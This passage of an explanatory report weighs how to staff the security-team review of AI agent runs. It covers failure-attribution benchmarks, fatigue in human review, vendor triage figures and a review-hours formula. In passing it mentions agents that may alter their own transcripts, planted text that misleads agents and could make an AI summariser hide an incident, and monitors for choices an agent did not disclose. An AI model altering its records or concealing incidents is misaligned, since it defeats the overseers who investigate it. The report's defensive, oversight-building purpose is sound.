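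The need for round-the-clock cover is another reason to use existing analysts. Keeping one seat staffed 168 hours a week takes about five people, if each covers roughly 35 hours after holidays, illness and training. A SOC that runs around the clock already has these people. A new agent team would probably work only office hours at first, and such a team would have been off duty during OpenAI's weekend alerts.

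The weakness of this arrangement is that a general analyst may misjudge a good alert. OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to the right agents but let the run continue. An analyst who sees one agent case a month has little chance to learn how models behave when given an impossible task, or how to read a transcript that an agent may have altered.

### The case for a separate team

Specialists would get that practice, and they could also look after evidence that a conventional SOC has no reason to collect. The open-source project AegisAgent takes this idea furthest, with a separate monitoring system and console for agents. When an agent proposes a risky action, the system freezes the details and computes a hash of them. A person's approval applies only to that hash and can be used only once. If the agent changes the action, the hash no longer matches and the software blocks it. Linked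 receipts let an analyst prove later what the person approved.

The design addresses a real problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one a system executes. But an existing SIEM could store the same receipts, so the design is a better reason to keep good records than to add a second console.

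Independence is a stronger reason for separation. A SOC that uses AI agents may have to investigate its own, such as the AI analyst at Patel's unnamed firm. Someone outside the SOC should lead a case like that. Internal audit or another security group could do it, so a permanent team isn't required.

### How well AI systems find the faulty step

The best argument for having AI systems read the records is the amount of material. METR and Redwood Research, for example, needed a model to do most of their reading. Software can also read every flagged run as soon as it ends, at any hour. Researchers have tested whether models read well enough by giving them records of agent runs and asking them to find the fault.

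*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and its "decisive error". An error is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, and the benchmark uses the earliest such error. In the Halden case this would be call 7, because telephoning the supplier at that point would have got the money to the right account.

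*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task. Its 148 records come from agents that researched questions or fixed software, and contain 841 errors marked by hand. A model had to give the location and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent overall. The records of the software tasks averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them in full.

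Two benchmarks from 2026 also test the ability to find the one step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 longer failed runs, averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original error.

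| Benchmark | Failed runs | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the best method | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, a 200-run subset, GPT-5.6 Sol with the same method | 200 | 64.5% | 30.0% |

The rows don't form a single trend because the runs and definitions differ. Results on the older test have improved, and five methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash now find the exact step in 30 to 36 per cent of cases. The same five methods found it in only 3 to 13 per cent of cases on LongRCA Bench. The benchmark's own method, which compares suspicious steps with the instructions that led to them, reached 24 per cent.

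On LongRCA Bench, always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would find the right agent 40.3 per cent of the time, so 51.1 per cent is a modest gain. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar check on 143 of the TRAIL records. GPT-4o never found the exact step, while guessing the middle of every record was right 10 per cent of the time on research tasks and 3 per cent on software tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, but a company testing an AI reader should compare the reader's results with a simple guess like this.

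People often disagree on the faulty step too. When two annotators for LongRCA Bench independently read the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 per cent. The annotators were computer science students, and experts settled their disagreements afterwards, so these figures don't limit how well a model or a trained analyst could do. But the disagreement suggests that identifying the step where a run went wrong is often a matter of judgement.

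The answer can also depend on how fault is defined. TraceElephant assigns it to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, whereas LongRCA Bench assigns it to the original error. If the treasury agent's job had included verifying new bank details, the fault would have been at call 11 under TraceElephant's rule and at call 7 under LongRCA Bench's. Investigators should agree on whether they are looking for the original error or the missed check, because the two need different repairs.

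Whoever investigates will gain more from complete records than from the ability to rerun the agent, at least with present methods. On TraceElephant, step accuracy fell from 30 to 17 per cent when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system and left only the outputs. Giving the method a working copy of the system, so that it could rerun steps to test possible explanations, raised accuracy to 33 per cent. Most of these results assume that the investigator knows the correct outcome of the task. Without that knowledge, accuracy on the complete records was 26 per cent.

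How a company uses a model also affects how well it finds errors. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on TRAIL. When the model read a whole record at once, it gave the right place and type for 14.6 per cent of the errors it reported on research tasks and 1.4 per cent on software tasks. When their software had the model judge each operation separately and added checks on the run as a whole, the figures rose to 61.6 and 63.8 per cent. Madvil, Dym and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their measure counts only the errors a system reports, so a system could score well while missing many errors.

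Missed steps are a serious problem for an investigator. *CodeTracer* (2026) tested three models on runs by coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most, but still only about 55 per cent of the steps that contributed to a failure. GPT-5 stopped searching sooner and missed more. Structured methods don't help everywhere. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), one such method with GPT-5.1 found the exact step in 31 per cent of cases on one dataset, against 3 per cent for a single prompt. On the Who&When dataset, it hardly improved on simpler methods.

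An AI reader can still be useful if a person can check its work quickly. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes down constraints a run should satisfy, then tests each step against them and lists the violations with their evidence. An analyst can look up each violation in the original record, which is much easier than assessing a general statement that an agent went wrong at step 73.

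These benchmarks are also easier than the job because nearly all of them start with a run already known to have failed, usually through an ordinary mistake. An Agent SOC often has to decide whether a successful run did something improper, and whose authority it used. Researchers have begun to study tasks closer to the job. *AgentTracer* (2026) tries to trace a harmful action back to the planted text that caused it, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that an agent did not tell its user about.

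An AI investigator reads the same planted text that may have fooled the first agent. AegisAgent's design therefore gives the model no tools and uses it only to summarise incidents after fixed rules have decided what to block. This limits the damage an injection can do, but a successful one could still make the incident look harmless in the summary, so the analyst needs to see the original text next to it.

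### How well people review agents

Asking a person to check the AI's findings only helps if they actually do it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined of problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

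Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. According to the study, someone who keeps approving an agent's requests may be acting out of habit rather than growing trust. This also matters to investigators, because a log entry showing that a person clicked "approve" is good evidence that the agent asked, but much weaker evidence that the person understood and authorised the result.

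Reviewing an agent's actions after the event is also difficult. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants found plain lists of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. A display designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy, which in a SOC could lead an analyst to close a case too early. The paper reporting the studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), cautions that the participants all worked for one large technology firm and used only one agent system, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

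Spot checks seem to be common. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company. According to *Plans They Abandon*, such developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Their tasks were fairly small, which made checking afterwards easier than it would be for a long run.

Most of this research concerns developers and other users, who want the agent to finish their work. A security analyst has more reason to be suspicious and should have more training, so might do better, but would face the same long records and a longer queue. It would be sensible to plant a few known faults in the review queue and measure how many the analysts find, since their confidence may be a poor guide to their accuracy.

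### Microsoft's and Elastic's figures for AI triage

Companies already use AI to sort ordinary security alerts, and two vendors have published results from their own operations. According to Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, security staff supervised the agents behind the company's 75 per cent figure for phishing and malware investigations. The article doesn't report how much work remained for the staff or how often the agents were wrong. Microsoft expects analysts to spend more time validating agents' investigations and handling ambiguous cases, which makes how well they review the agents' work more important.

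Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its AI at first reached the same verdict as the analyst in about 60 per cent of cases. Analysts stopped reading its summaries, because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case themselves. Elastic then gave the AI written guidance for each detection rule, information about the employee, and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. Agreement rose to 92 per cent, although the model stayed the same.

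That 92 per cent measures agreement, and Elastic's analysts can see the AI's verdict before they choose their own. They can also close a case and mark the AI correct with a single click. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the habit that *Let the Agent Do It?* describes. Elastic could find out how much by having analysts judge a random sample of cases before they see the verdict.

In a separate account, Elastic reports that its system takes less than three minutes to complete an investigation that took an analyst 30. The system handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. Fixed database queries close the obvious false positives before any model processes them, and a model then closes others that it rates as high-confidence false positives. No analyst reviews the alerts closed at either stage, so someone needs to sample those too, to check for wrong closures.

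All these figures concern conventional alerts, and agent investigations would lack some of what made Elastic's system accurate. A common detection rule may have dozens of recently closed cases, but a new agent has almost none, and its tasks may change every week. Elastic's use of fixed queries should carry over more easily, because software can check whether an agent used a tool outside its task envelope without relying on a model's judgment.

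### A staffing calculation

The number of people a company needs depends mainly on how many runs it has to review. If *N* is the number of agent runs a day, *f* the share that monitoring flags and *m* the minutes a person spends on each flagged run, the daily hours of review are

*H* = *N* × *f* × *m* / 60

Thirty minutes is a reasonable starting value for *m*. The three Who&When experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per record.

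There is no reliable published figure for *f*, so it has to be an assumption. The low end could be the roughly 0.1 per cent of chance alerts estimated for the output-size condition in SC Media's sample rule. At the other end, Bühler and colleagues found unrelated behaviour in at least 16 of 264 successful test runs, or 6 per cent. The hours of review each day would then be:

| Agent runs a day | 0.1% flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged |
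|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 50 hours | 250 hours |

If each analyst has six hours a day for this work, a company with 1,000 agent runs a day, 1 per cent of them flagged, would need nearly one analyst. With 10,000 runs a day, it would need between eight and nine. If 5 per cent of those 10,000 runs were flagged, it would need about 42 analysts, and it should improve its detection rules before hiring anyone.

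An AI reader could reduce these numbers. Suppose it prepares each case so that a person can check the finding in 10 minutes, and one case in five still needs a full 30-minute reading. The average falls to 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes, and the team for 10,000 runs at 1 per cent falls from more than eight people to between four and five. If half the cases need the full reading, the average is 25 minutes, a saving of a sixth. The saving therefore depends much more on the quality of the AI's findings than on how fast it produces them.

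The calculation covers only the review of flagged runs. It excludes regular searches of old runs and work on serious incidents, which can take several people days or weeks. Half an hour may also be too short to review a run that has several hundred steps or requires records from another company.

### Organisations that can do without a dedicated analyst

A company with up to a few hundred runs a day can usually give the work to an existing SOC analyst, with a trained deputy for absences. If the manufacturer in the Halden case had 500 runs a day and flagged 1 per cent of them, the five reviews would take two and a half hours a day. At this size, SC Media's hand-maintained list of agents should be enough at first. On-call staff need written permission to pause an agent before the specialist arrives.

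The number of runs can understate the risk when an agent can move money or publish software. Reviewing 50 such runs a day would take 25 hours, which is more than four analysts could manage. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need would take less work. If the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent had been unable to edit supplier records, there would have been no edits for analysts to review.

Companies that mainly use agents inside someone else's product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, can often do without a specialist too, because the provider holds much of the evidence. Their contract should give them access to the records and a contact who will answer during an incident. A small organisation that pays an outside firm to monitor its security should ask whether that firm accepts agent records and can stop an agent.

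Dedicated analysts make sense for companies running thousands of agents that can change important systems, and for AI developers that test models with safeguards switched off. They could work as a specialist group within the SOC, using the same console and on-call rota, while someone outside the SOC leads any case involving the SOC's own agents. AI developers need dedicated analysts most, because their agents may behave in ways that no existing playbook describes.
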